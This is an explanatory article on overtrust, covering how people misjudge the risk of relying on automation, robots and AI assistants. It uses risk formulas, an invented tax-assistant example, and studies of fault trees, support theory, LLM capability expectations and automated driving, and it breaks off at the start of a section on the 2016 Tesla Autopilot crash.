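# Overtrust and unseen failure modes: why people misjudge the risk of systems they think cannot fail

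## Overtrust as a mistaken estimate of risk

People overtrust a machine, or another person, when they underestimate the risk of relying on it. Early research dealt mostly with autopilots and factory automation, and later work took in robots, partly self-driving cars, and AI assistants. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See describe two accidents involving overtrust. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. People can also make the opposite mistake, undertrust, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

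The trustor is the person who relies on something and bears a loss if it fails. The trustee is the person or machine ("the system") they rely on. A failure mode is one way a system can go wrong. Missing a pedestrian and braking hard for a shadow are two failure modes of an automatic brake. Reliance is using a system or following its output, whatever the person believes about it.

Risk here means expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk lists other senses, including the probability of an unwanted event. Probability alone is not enough for this subject, because people also misjudge how bad a failure would be. Perceived risk is the trustor's estimate of the expected loss. A trustor overtrusts when perceived risk is lower than the true risk and undertrusts when it is higher. Calibrated trust matches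 what the system can do in the conditions at hand.

### Willingness, attitude or belief

Researchers disagree about what trust is. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control that party. The trustor takes a risk only by acting on that willingness, as when a supervisor hands an important account to an employee. In this model, the trustor compares the level of trust with the perceived risk and acts if the trust is greater. "Perceived risk" here covers only the gains and losses of the situation, apart from anything the trustor thinks about this particular trustee.

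Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help the trustor reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the trustor is vulnerable. They base this on the work of the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so trust does not always lead to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

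In *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) define trust as the belief, held by a trustor who has put something at risk, that the trustee will act in a way that mitigates the risk. They start from Mayer's definition and replace vulnerability with risk, because a robot can use risk in its calculations. They chose the word "belief" because it already has a technical meaning in game theory, the mathematical study of interacting decisions, where beliefs are the evidence a player uses to estimate what another player will do.

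Lee and See's chain largely reconciles the three. A belief about the system shapes an attitude, the attitude shapes a willingness, and the willingness may lead to reliance. The belief matters most for overtrust because it can be compared with a fact. A willingness can be rash, but showing this requires pointing to the estimate behind it.

Many philosophers would object to treating trust as an estimate of risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains that most of them take trust to be reliance plus some further ingredient. A person whose alarm clock breaks may be disappointed, but the clock has not betrayed anyone. "Risk-assessment views", on which trusting someone just means seeing a low risk in relying on them, lose this distinction between disappointment and betrayal. That is a serious fault in a theory of friendship or promising, but it matters much less in a theory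 of why people lose money or get hurt by machines, because the loss is the same size whether or not the victim feels betrayed. Machines are a bigger problem for Mayer's definition, which covers only a party whom the trustor perceives as acting with volition. For Mayer and colleagues, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather.

Definitions of overtrust vary. *The perils of Pollyanna*, an earlier work on trust between people, defines it as trust that exceeds what the conditions warrant. Lee and See define it as trust that exceeds the system's capabilities. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for AI systems, quantifies the same idea, defining overtrust as trust that exceeds the machine's estimated trustworthiness by more than a set threshold. In 2018, Wagner and two co-authors defined overtrust in terms of risk, as a person underestimating the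 loss that a failure would bring, the chance that the robot will make such a mistake, or both. Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues repeat this definition in *Overtrusting robots*. They found no settled definition in the field and called for more work on one.

The capability and risk definitions of overtrust usually agree, but they can differ when someone misjudges how severe a failure would be. Suppose a driver knows exactly how often a car's lane-keeping system drifts but thinks a drift means a scraped wheel, when on this road it means a head-on collision. The driver's trust is calibrated on Lee and See's definition because it matches the system's capability, but it is overtrust on the risk definition because the driver greatly underestimates the loss. *CRiDiT* accounts for the stakes only through its threshold, which its designers recommend setting lower where the risk is higher. The risk definition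 is better for explaining harm because it includes both the likelihood of a failure and its severity.

### The framework of 2018

Wagner and colleagues model a situation that involves trust as a game between a trustor and a trustee. The trustor moves first, choosing between a trusting action, which exposes them to a loss, and a no-trust action, which does not. The trustee then either violates the trust or maintains it, which mitigates the risk. The paper's example is the trust fall, the party game in which one person leans backwards and another is supposed to catch them. Leaning back is the trusting action and staying upright is the no-trust action. Wagner and colleagues borrow only the table of outcomes from game theory. They do not assume that the players know the game in advance or act from rational self-interest.

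A situation demands trust, on this account, if it meets four conditions:

1. After the trusting action, the trustor's outcome depends on what the trustee does. The difference between a catch and a drop has to exceed some small constant, ε₁, because tiny losses hardly affect anyone's decisions.
2. After the no-trust action, the outcome does not depend on the trustee, or varies by less than a second small constant, ε₂.
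3. The trustor ranks the outcomes in a fixed order. Trust maintained is better than not trusting, and not trusting is better than trust violated.
4. The trustor believes that the trustee will maintain trust with a probability above some sufficiently large constant, k.

The conditions exclude many situations that look like trust. For example, a passenger whose plane is already in the air depends entirely on the pilot but has no untrusting action available, so the second and third conditions fail. However, the conditions do not require the trustor to be right. A situation still counts as one of trust if the belief in condition 4 is false or the trustor misjudges the outcomes in condition 3, which makes overtrust possible.

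To test whether ordinary people recognise the conditions, Wagner and colleagues had 128 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, read short stories about an investment, a navigation task or a hiring decision. The readers judged whether the character's choice indicated trust. When the story met all four conditions, 93% of 640 responses agreed that it showed trust. When the story was written to violate at least one, only 66% of 896 responses agreed that it did not. The researchers noticed that readers tended to invent reasons for their answers when a story was hard to relate to familiar social life. People therefore readily call a case trust when it meets the conditions, but they sometimes also see trust when it doesn't. The readers had nothing of their own at stake. The framework also fits less well with the same group's staged fire evacuation, in which people followed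 a robot that had already made a mistake.

The conditions settle whether a situation calls for trust. How much risk it carries is a matter for the formula:

R = Σ L(y) · p(y)

Here y runs over the things the trustee might do, L(y) is what the trustor loses if the trustee does y, and p(y) is the probability of y. In the trust fall there is one term, the harm from hitting the ground times the probability that nobody catches the trustor. L is higher if there are rusty nails on the ground instead of grass, and p is higher if the catcher is too small or is laughing and looking elsewhere.

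The trustor then compares R with θ, a personal quantity that Wagner and colleagues call risk-aversion. The comparison makes sense only if θ is the largest expected loss the person will accept, so a cautious person has a low θ despite the name. A person's θ also depends on the kind of risk. A wealthy person, for example, may gamble freely with money but avoid emotional risk altogether. R is the risk as the trustor perceives it, which Wagner and colleagues explicitly say drives the decision, whatever the true value.

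Keeping R and θ apart prevents the common confusion between misjudging a risk and choosing to take it. A stunt performer who knows the odds exactly and leans back over broken glass is not overtrusting anyone, because the estimate is right and the ceiling is high. A timid person who mistakes the glass for grass but stays upright has underestimated the risk without relying on anyone. Inagaki and Itoh (2013) make much the same distinction for driver-assistance systems, where overtrust concerns how the driver diagnoses the situation and overreliance concerns which action the driver selects.

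*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as distinct concepts but measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow an AI's predictions. Such a count cannot show whether users think the risk is low or are willing to accept a high one.

### Four errors in one sum

The 2018 definition already names two places where the sum can go wrong, the loss and the chance. *A theoretical conceptualization for overtrust* (2018) likewise uses the risk equation to take overtrust apart. It helps to divide the chance further, because people get it wrong in ways that call for different remedies. That gives four errors:

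- A failure mode is missing from the sum. The trustor never thought of it.
- A probability is too low. The trustor knows that the failure can happen and thinks it rarer than it is.
- A loss is too low. The trustor has the frequency right and expects the damage to be smaller.
- The environment is the wrong one. The trustor's figures are correct for some other set of conditions.

Leaving a failure mode out of a risk estimate has the same effect on the total as giving it a probability of zero, but the omission is harder to correct. People can look up a better probability for a failure they know about, but not for one they have never thought of. According to the online encyclopedia EncycloReader, Kaplan and Garrick proposed in 1981 to define risk as a triplet of scenarios, probabilities and consequences. This well-known definition keeps the list of events separate from their probabilities.

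The formula must also account for the environment. A failure rate depends on the conditions, e, so p(y) is really p(y | e), the probability of y given e. A trustor who works in conditions e but uses the rates for conditions e′ can get the wrong total even if every figure is correct for e′. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) ties calibration to a system's actual capability under the operating conditions users encounter. Lee and See make a related point when they call trust specific if a person adjusts it to the particular function in use and to changes in the situation. A person with one general level of trust for the whole machine will trust it just as much in situations where it performs badly.

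An invented example shows how the errors work, and lets us set the true probabilities ourselves. In this example, an AI assistant prepares and files a tax return, and it has three failure modes.

| Failure mode | Probability | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a small credit | 0.001 | $100 | $0.10 |
| Misses a large deduction | 0.02 | $500 | $10.00 |
| Leaves out some income, which brings a penalty | 0.005 | $5,000 | $25.00 |
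| Total | | | $35.10 |

For $10, the filer can buy a check that catches every error. It is worth buying because it removes an expected loss of $35.10. If the filer has thought only of the small credit, which is the least frequent and least harmful failure on the list, the perceived risk is $0.10 and the filer declines the check. Overlooking the other two failures therefore costs the filer $25.10 in expectation, which is the $35.10 loss minus the $10 saved on the check.

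The other three errors can do similar damage, though they need not. The table sets one invented case of each beside the first.

| Error | What the filer believes | Perceived risk | Buys the $10 check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing failure modes | Only the small credit can go wrong | $0.10 | No |
| Probabilities too low | The two larger failures are ten times rarer than they are | $3.60 | No |
| Loss too low | Omitted income costs $500, because the filer forgets the penalty | $12.60 | Yes |
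| Wrong environment | Rates of 0.002 and 0.0002 for the two larger failures, correct for people with a single salary but not for this self-employed filer | $2.10 | No |

In the third row, the filer overtrusts by $22.50 but still makes the right decision. Overtrust is a mistake in the estimate, and it changes behaviour only when the estimate falls on the wrong side of a decision threshold. If the check cost $20, the same filer would wrongly decline it.

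Errors can also cancel out. A filer who has never thought of omitted income might believe that the assistant misses large deductions in 7% of returns. That term comes to $35, and adding ten cents for the small credit brings the total to $35.10, which equals the true risk. By the definition, this person does not overtrust. The correct total is enough for a decision about the whole system, but it may be useless for a decision about part of it. If someone offers a $20 check that catches only missed deductions, the filer will think it a bargain because they expect it to save $35, when it actually saves $10.

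A correct estimate of the risk also doesn't always mean relying less on the system. Suppose an accountant would do the return for $60 without mistakes. Hiring the accountant is the no-trust action, and all four of Wagner and colleagues' conditions hold if the filer thinks the assistant is likely enough to get the return right. A filer who goes by expected cost and knows the true risk still prefers the assistant alone, at $35.10, to the accountant, and prefers the assistant with the check, at $10, to both. A filer who knows the risk would pay the accountant only if they strongly disliked risk and no check were available. Overtrust changed the first filer's decision only by leading them to skip the check.

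Complacency and automation bias are easy to confuse with overtrust, but they describe what people do rather than how they estimate risk. Complacency is checking a system less than its true risk warrants. The filer who declines the $10 check does this because of overtrust, but a tired or hurried person may do it even with an accurate estimate of the risk. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output over conflicting information. For example, the filer might have a bank statement showing a payment that the return omits, and file the return anyway.

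### When the probability is zero

In the limiting case, the trustor takes the probability of every failure to be zero, so R is zero whatever the losses are, whether the penalty is $5,000 or $5 million. Any ceiling θ above zero is then high enough, and no check is worth paying for. The stakes ought to make a person more careful, but they no longer affect the decision. If the trustor instead puts the probability at one in a million, a large enough loss will still make the product of probability and loss worth worrying about.

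The zero also resists correction. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the new probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E)

Let H be the hypothesis that the assistant is capable of a serious error. Bayes' theorem multiplies P(H) by the likelihood of the evidence, so if P(H) starts at zero, it stays there however strong the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* likewise describes how surprising evidence raises belief in a hypothesis unless that belief starts at zero. Suppose a report of botched tax returns is a thousand times likelier if the assistant can make serious errors than if it cannot. A filer who put P(H) at one in a million would raise it to about one in a thousand after reading the report, and to roughly even odds after a second, independent report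 of equal strength. A filer who began at zero would remain at zero after any number of such reports.

Seeing the failure at first hand makes the difficulty worse. If the filer believed that a serious error could not occur, and E is that error, then P(E) is zero and the formula gives no answer because it requires dividing by zero. In stating the rule, an earlier version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assumes that the evidence had an initial probability above zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley used the name Cromwell's rule for the practical lesson that people should reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that are true or false as a matter of logic.

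Real people are not bound by the theorem, and a filer who gets a $5,000 penalty notice will probably think again. But the filer cannot use Bayes' rule to work out how much to revise the old estimate, because it gave the failure a probability of zero, and so has to make up a new one. Probably few people would say "zero" if asked for a number. They may never ask whether the system can fail, and so make the same choices as someone who has asked and decided that it cannot.

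The word "overtrust" may not fit this case. Mayer and colleagues adopt a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann between trust and confidence. A person who leaves the house every morning without a weapon, and does not consider doing otherwise, has confidence. Trust requires that the person see the chance of disappointment and go ahead anyway. By that standard, the filer who is certain that the assistant cannot err does not trust it, and so cannot trust it too much. The *Trust* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point, that with a guarantee there would be no need to trust. The filer, however, only believes there is a guarantee, and has an expected loss of $35.10 per return whether the attitude is called trust or confidence.

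## Failure modes that people leave out

Leaving a failure mode out of a risk estimate does less damage when people allow for failures they haven't thought of. For example, the buyer of a new device could list three ways it might go wrong and set aside some probability for everything else. Experiments on such lists, dating back to the 1970s, found that people do set some probability aside, but far too little.

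### A fault tree with branches missing

Engineers draw fault trees to work out how a complex system might fail. The failure goes at the top, and each branch below it holds a group of causes. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used a familiar failure, a car that will not start. The full tree had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, mischief or vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 such cases and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

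Other participants got the same tree with three branches removed, so every case that belonged to a missing branch now belonged under "all other problems". College students who saw the full tree had put 7.8% of cases in that category and 39.0% under starting, ignition and mischief. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put 14.0% there. Students whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches instead should have put 61.1% there, but they put 22.7%. Most of the probability that should have moved to "all other problems" went to the remaining branches. The battery's share, for instance, rose from 26% to 43% when starting, ignition and mischief were removed.

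Fischhoff and colleagues found the same insensitivity in experienced car mechanics. The mechanics attributed 44% of cases to certain causes when those causes had their own branches, but only 22% when they had to think of the causes themselves under the remainder. They certainly knew that cars have ignition systems, but they didn't think of them when nothing in front of them served as a reminder. Expertise does help somewhat. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (Ofir, 2000) found that people who knew more about the subject made a smaller error than people who knew less, but still did not adjust completely.

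*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) found that people underestimate the causes missing from a fault tree mainly because of availability, meaning how easily those causes come to mind. The study also tested the effect of trust, since readers who believe a tree is an expert's work could reasonably assume that it covers the main causes. It varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and credibility explained none of the error. Ambiguous categories did add to the error. If the tree has no branch for the starting system, someone who thinks of a worn-out starter motor may file it under "battery". Some of the shortfall in the 1978 figures may therefore come from failures that people remembered but placed in another category.

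### Why the unlisted gets too little probability

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, built a general theory around results like these. They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so people may give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event, even though ordinary probability theory allows an event only one probability.

The theory starts from support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence a person sees for a hypothesis. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, give the rule for judging hypothesis A against its alternative B:

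P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory's other assumption concerns unpacking, which means replacing a general description with its parts. "Homicide" can be unpacked into "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger". If H is the general description and H₁ and H₂ are its parts, then

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

People therefore give a general description at most as much support as they give its separate parts in total, and usually less. Listing the parts can remind people of possibilities they would have overlooked, and it makes the others harder to ignore.

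In an invented example with the tax assistant from the previous section, "the return is correct" has support of 80, and the three ways of being wrong have support of 5, 5 and 10. A filer who considers each of the three puts the chance of an error at 20/100, or 20%. A filer with the same evidence who considers only "something is wrong" might give that vague description half the combined support of the three errors, or 10, and so estimate the chance at 10/90, or about 11%.

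Koehler and colleagues also proposed that the discount grows with the support for the hypothesis in focus, A. When the evidence for A is strong, people have less reason to consider each alternative separately. In the linear version, people multiply the support for the alternatives by w = 1 − b·s(A), where b is a positive constant. Suppose the assistant impresses a filer, and the support for "correct" rises from 80 to 120 while the support for each error stays the same. If b is set so that w was 0.5 before, w falls to 0.25. The estimated chance of an error then drops from 11% to 4%. For a filer who still considered each error separately, it would drop only from 20% to about 14%. If people judge machines this way, an impressive system lowers the perceived risk both through the evidence and because its users make less effort to look for exceptions.

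The evidence for the discount comes from judgments that had nothing to do with machines. In one of Koehler and colleagues' experiments, 115 people were told one course that each of various students had taken, and judged the probability that the student majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. Participants knew these were the only possible majors, so the four probabilities should have summed to one. They summed to more than one for all but seven participants. The excess was larger for courses such as statistics, which fit all four majors, than for courses such as modern physics, which fit none of them well. Other researchers have found totals above one among physicians and options traders.

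This result also limits what we can conclude about overtrust. If four probabilities sum to more than one, at least one of them is too high. So support theory predicts that people will underrate failures they lump together, but it also allows for them to overrate a failure that someone has just described to them. Fischhoff and colleagues compared one group's estimates with another's, not with repair records, so they showed that at least one group was wrong, but not which. The reason to call the shorter list the worse one is that the mechanics knew about the missing causes and would presumably have agreed, if asked, that those causes belonged in the total.

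*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* supports a rival explanation that doesn't involve memory, reporting that people lean towards spreading probability evenly over the categories they are given. Cutting a seven-branch tree to four would then raise an even share from 1/7 to 1/4, a factor of 1.75. The students' estimate for the remainder rose from 7.8% to 14.0%, a factor of 1.8. The match may be partly luck, since their shares were far from even to begin with. But other results from the 1978 study also fit this explanation. Splitting one branch into two made people think it more important, while adding detail underneath the branches changed little. Both explanations are probably partly right, because Russo and Kolzow looked separately at which causes people could generate and still found that availability mattered. Under either explanation, whoever lists the failures strongly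 influences the reader's estimate.

The theory implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities sum to exactly one. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* (Idson, Krantz and colleagues, 2001) reports sums both above and below one, and proposes an extension that permits both. People assign too little probability to a vague remainder whichever version is right, and this is the finding that matters most for missing failure modes.

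### Knowing how to use a machine and knowing how it works

People could make up for a short list by working out the missing failures from how the machine works, but most people know less about that than they think. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure, in which participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote out, step by step, how four of the items worked, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings dropped after they tried to explain an item. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

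Part of the reason may be that "how does this work?" has two meanings. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker, who wants to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio waves work. Everyday use mostly teaches the steps that lead to success, so after pairing the phone many times, that person can fairly claim to know how the speaker works, but this knowledge doesn't help predict how it will fail.

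For overtrust, the harm would come from people's confidence in their own knowledge. People who think they understand a car's automatic steering believe they already know what could go wrong with it, so they have less reason to ask than people who know they don't understand it. This is an inference, since Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated their understanding and did not list failures. A later paper, *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023), found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, which weakens the inference slightly. If explaining a zipper lowers people's confidence about can openers, some of the drop must be a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of particular gaps in what they know about can openers.

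Educated people have this problem too. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes lay explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and adds that scientists may not be so different. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) predicts that the illusion will grow as answers become easier to get, because people may mistake what a search engine or an AI can supply for their own knowledge. This prediction is plausible but not yet confirmed.

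### Filling the gap by generalising

People who don't understand how a system works can still judge it by what they have seen it do. They see it succeed at one task and infer that it will succeed at others. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies these inferences for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Its "human generalisation function" describes how strongly a person believes that a model will answer one question correctly, given another question and whether the model answered that one correctly.

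Two hypothetical models show why the pattern of failures matters. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who sees that the first model can do only arithmetic will use it only for arithmetic and get no wrong answers. A user who sees the second do multivariable calculus will assume that it can also do single-variable calculus. If this user asks equal numbers of all three types of question, a third of the answers will be wrong, even though the second model is at least as good as the first at every type.

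To study how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues recruited participants online and collected 18,972 pairs of predictions. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard sets of AI tests, covering subjects from law and literature to logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to get a question right, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they revised nothing. For example, seeing a model's answer about a television sitcom did not change their minds about its arithmetic. The researchers therefore used a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that were more likely to prompt a revision. BERT also served as a stand-in for the participants in later tests. It predicted a 46% chance of revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, which suggests that people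 take more notice of a mistake than of a success.

Some of the participants' inferences were badly wrong. Seeing Meta's Llama-2 answer one question correctly made them more confident about a second question, which it then got wrong. The model calculated an economic quantity but got a simple arithmetic problem wrong. It followed a series of position swaps in a football team but failed a puzzle with almost the same wording. It correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on but could not identify which of two characters had done something clearly wrong.

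Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well people's expectations fitted them. For each question the score is

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's belief that it will be right, and α is the weight on wrong answers. The researchers rescale the result to lie between zero and one. An α of 1 suits a user who will rely on the model whenever success is likelier than failure, and an α of 99 suits one who wants to be 99% sure.

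| Model | Score for a user who needs 50% confidence | Score for a user who needs 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Mistral Instruct (7B) | 0.517 | 0.384 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, matched people's expectations best when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered a lot. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. The reversal in their figures is very small, with only 0.013 separating the best and worst models in the last column. The researchers estimated the scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions, using BERT's predictions of what people would believe.

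The level of the scores is more informative than their order. When wrong answers weigh 99 times as much as right ones, the score is close to the average of 1 − b over the questions that the model got wrong. A score near 0.38 therefore means that the simulated users gave wrong answers a roughly 60% chance of being right, whichever model they were judging. For a model that gets most questions right, 60% may even be too low overall, but the simulated users could not tell which questions it would get wrong. All eight models are now old, so the scores are out of date. The way people generalise has probably changed less, though Vafa and colleagues expect it to shift as people learn what these systems can do.

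People have a sensible reason to make these inferences. Among humans, related abilities usually occur together, and someone who can do the hard version of a task can nearly always do the easy one. *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots* (Malle, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) argues that people carry this assumption over to robots. A robot that greets people with "Hi, how are you?" may be unable to understand speech. Another may tutor a child well but be unable to recognise that the child is choking on a toy. A parent would never leave a child alone with such a tutor, but may not think to ask whether the robot can notice choking, because any human tutor could. *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) describes a similar inference, in which a machine's good performance in one setting convinces people that it will perform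 well in another.

Unlike the parent, participants in the language-model survey had the possible failure pointed out to them, because Vafa and colleagues asked how likely the model was to get a particular question right. Their results therefore show people underestimating the probability of a failure they had been prompted to consider. In everyday use nobody asks the question, and users may not consider the failure at all, so the survey probably understates the problem.

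### Drivers who saw the obstacle

Most of this evidence comes from people answering questions, with nothing to lose. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, put 76 people in real cars on a test track. The cars drove themselves, with highly reliable but imperfect automation. The drivers had been told about its limits and their duty to supervise it, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. After a long stretch of faultless driving, the automation failed to avoid an obstacle, either a stationary car or a bag. Twenty-one drivers, or 28%, hit it while looking straight at it. *How do we know the driver is in the loop* (Ljung Aust, 2020), a set of slides by one of the experimenters, gives the same number of crashes.

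Inattention, the usual explanation for a crash of this kind, does not fit drivers who had the obstacle in view and their hands already on the wheel. Victor and colleagues conclude that a key part of being engaged in driving is cognitive, by which they mean understanding that one needs to act. The drivers who crashed appear to have expected the car to deal with the obstacle, and by the time it was clear that the car would not, they had no time left to react.

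*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, provides similar evidence. In Level 2 driving, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Drivers first acted on a hazard significantly later in this mode than when they drove themselves, and came closer to a collision. The automation had little effect on when they first looked at the hazard. The researchers found one significant difference in looking times but suspect that it arose by chance. The drivers had their hands off the wheel, so part of the delay could be the time they needed to grab it. That cannot explain the crashes on the Volvo test track, where drivers had their hands on the wheel.

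However, gaze is an imperfect guide to attention, because a driver can look at an object while thinking about something else, and an eye-tracker can't detect the difference. People on a test track may also reasonably assume that the experimenters would not let them come to harm, and a driver heading for a bag may decide that hitting it won't matter. Such a driver expects the loss to be small and may have no false belief about the car. Still, a wrong belief explains more of what happened than inattention does, because it accounts for why people who were looking did nothing.

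It is less clear that these drivers had left the failure out of their estimate, because the experimenters had told them that the system had limits. A driver may have remembered this and thought a failure very unlikely, or accepted it as a general statement without connecting it to the object ahead. "The system has limitations" is a vague catch-all, much like "all other problems", and support theory predicts that people will give such a description too little weight. A driver could more easily recognise the danger on the road from a specific warning, such as "The car may not brake for a stationary object after the vehicle in front moves aside". The experiment did not separate these explanations, and most of the drivers, given the same kind of car and warnings, avoided the obstacle.

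### When a missing failure does little harm

Leaving out a failure mode lowers the estimated risk by that failure's probability times its loss. A filer who forgets that the tax assistant sometimes misses a small credit underestimates the risk by ten cents. That is too little to change any reasonable decision, and listing every failure that small would take more time than the list is worth. But a hundred such omissions add up to $10, the full price of the check the filer was considering, so the combined size of the omitted failures matters even when none of them looks important.

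People also overestimate some dangers. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people how often Americans died from each of 41 causes. The participants overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also overestimated some causes, such as homicide and tornadoes, and underestimated others, such as diabetes and asthma, relative to causes that were equally common. This is consistent with the fault-tree results because the experimenters named every cause, so participants couldn't leave one out. People can give a rare danger no probability at all when nobody mentions it and too much once someone does, especially if it makes a good story.

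An incomplete list of failure modes therefore does not always produce overtrust. Suppose a filer reads a news story about an assistant that left out a customer's income, which led to a $5,000 penalty. The filer has never thought about missed credits or deductions, but now believes that omitted income affects 2% of returns, when the true rate is 0.5%. The perceived risk is $100, against a true risk of $35.10. The filer has left out two of the three failure modes and still undertrusts the assistant. If no check is for sale, the filer would pay an accountant $60 to avoid an expected loss of $35.10, and would be $24.90 worse off on average for having read the story.

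## Reliability that depends on the environment

A system's failure rate depends on the conditions it operates in, so even someone who has thought of every failure mode can misjudge the risk by using rates from different conditions. People tend to learn a rate under the conditions they have experienced and then apply it to conditions they haven't.

### How the mix of conditions sets the rate

The overall failure rate is a weighted average:

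P(failure) = Σ q(e) · p(e)

Here e stands for each environment in which people use the system, q(e) is the share of uses in e, and p(e) is the failure rate there. The shares sum to one.

Suppose a system fails in 0.1% of uses in familiar conditions and 10% of uses in rare ones. If the rare conditions make up 1% of uses, the overall failure rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10%, or about 0.2%. If they come to make up 30%, the rate is 0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 10%, or about 3.1%, which is about fifteen times higher even though the system is the same.

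| Share of uses in rare conditions | Overall failure rate | Share of all failures that happen in rare conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 92% |
| 30% | 3.1% | 98% |

Someone who has used a system only in familiar conditions will put its failure rate at 0.1%, which is right for those conditions but a hundred times too low for rare ones, where the rate is 10%. Looking up the average rate of 0.2% doesn't help much, because it is twice too high for familiar conditions and still fifty times too low for rare ones.

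Trust can also change the conditions in which people use a system. A driver who at first uses automatic steering only on empty motorways, and finds that it works, may start using it in town and in heavy rain. The driver's low estimate of the risk was correct for empty motorways, but it no longer applies in these new conditions.

Averages can also mislead people who compare two systems used in different conditions. Suppose human drivers fail half as often as the invented system in both kinds of conditions, at 0.05% and 5%, but spend half their time in the rare ones. Their average failure rate is about 2.5%. The system's average is 0.2% if only 1% of its use is in rare conditions. It then looks more than twelve times safer than a human driver, although it fails twice as often in the same conditions.

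### The conditions a system is built for

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, lists examples such as road type, location, weather, light, speed range and the clarity of lane markings. The standards body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and only Level 5 has no limits on where it should work.

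To use a limited system safely, drivers have to know the conditions it is designed for and notice when they leave them. Liu and Hiraoka (2019), in *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system*, describe several ways drivers can fail to do this. A driver who doesn't know that a lane-keeping system finds the lines by camera may use it where the lines are unclear. Rain and snow can interfere with automatic brakes that rely on radar, and glare and shadow can interfere with those that rely on cameras. A car programmed with one country's traffic rules may misread another country's signs. Liu and Hiraoka arrived at these cases by reasoning rather than by observing them in drivers. They also argue that drivers can hardly tell in the moment whether the system can handle what is ahead, and usually find out afterwards.

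A manufacturer can build a system that will not switch on outside its domain, or it can describe the domain in the owner's manual and rely on the driver to stay within it.

### The Tesla crash of May 2016

Tesla's Autopilot combines a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it throughout. According to the manual, Tesla intended Autosteer for highways and limited-access roads, which traffic can join and leave only by ramps. However, the car let drivers turn it on almost anywhere it could detect lane markings.

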